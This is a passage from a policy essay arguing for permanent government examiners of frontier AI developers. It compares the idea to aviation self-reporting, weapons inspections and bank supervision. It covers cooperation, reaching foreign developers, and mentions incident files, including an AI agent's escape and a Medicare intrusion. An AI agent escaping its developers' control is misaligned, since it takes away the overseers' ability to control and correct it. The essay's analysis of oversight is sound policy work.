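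All three American proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. Formal independence offers some protection, but perhaps not much, since President Trump removed the vice-chair of the NTSB, an independent agency, in May 2025. A narrower mandate may help more. An order about a chatbot's opinions would be easy to challenge if the law limited examiners to catastrophic risks and incidents, required them to record each request, and let a court or inspector general review those records.

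Treaty inspections have also been misused. In 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it harder for later inspectors to deny such accusations. An international AI inspectorate would face similar suspicion because the secrets it inspected would be worth stealing.

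### Whether companies would stop cooperating

A company that shares problems freely with a friendly tester may respond through lawyers to an examiner who can fine it. OpenAI gave its outside reviewers more transcripts than it had promised, but it might not do the same for a body that could shut down a model. The North Korean case suggests a similar risk, since a demand for more access ended most of the existing cooperation.

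Aviation provides better evidence because it has a compulsory system and a voluntary one operating at the same time. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential service to which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and it was neither a crime nor an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena people after a crash, but people have still sent NASA more than two million reports. NASA runs the service because aviation workers did not trust the regulator to run it.

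Compulsion and candour can coexist if the law rewards candour. A developer that promptly reported an agent's escape could receive a smaller fine or none, while one that hid it would face the full penalty. Voluntary cooperation is also less valuable if companies can withdraw it when it becomes embarrassing.

### What a standing body would repair

Permanent access would help most with incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. An examiner who could read OpenAI's incident files might have learned of the Medicare intrusion weeks before the company told Australia. She could also require the company to keep its logs from the start, and she would not have to rely on an executive who had not read them. She could run searches herself, which would remove most of the delay in agreeing on search terms.

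A standing body would also survive elections better than a congressional inquiry, since a new committee chair may not be interested in the previous chair's questions. Examiners would continue their work unless Congress or the president cut their funding or told them to stop.

Permanent examiners would not replace committees. Much of what they learned would stay confidential, and according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the July FRONTIER bill would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. Committees would still need to ask in public whether the examiners had done their job, as Congress did after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when it questioned the bank's supervisors as well as its former chief executive. Examiners also cannot recover what a company never wrote down, as the NTSB found at Boeing, although they can order the company to keep records in future.

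Foreign developers would remain the largest gap in oversight. The July FRONTIER bill covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer that sells to Americans, but the Commerce Department could not put an evaluator in the developer's office in China.

Only an agreement between governments could give inspectors that access, and each government would have to open its own companies to foreign inspectors in return. The United States has been reluctant to do so even under a treaty it has ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security.
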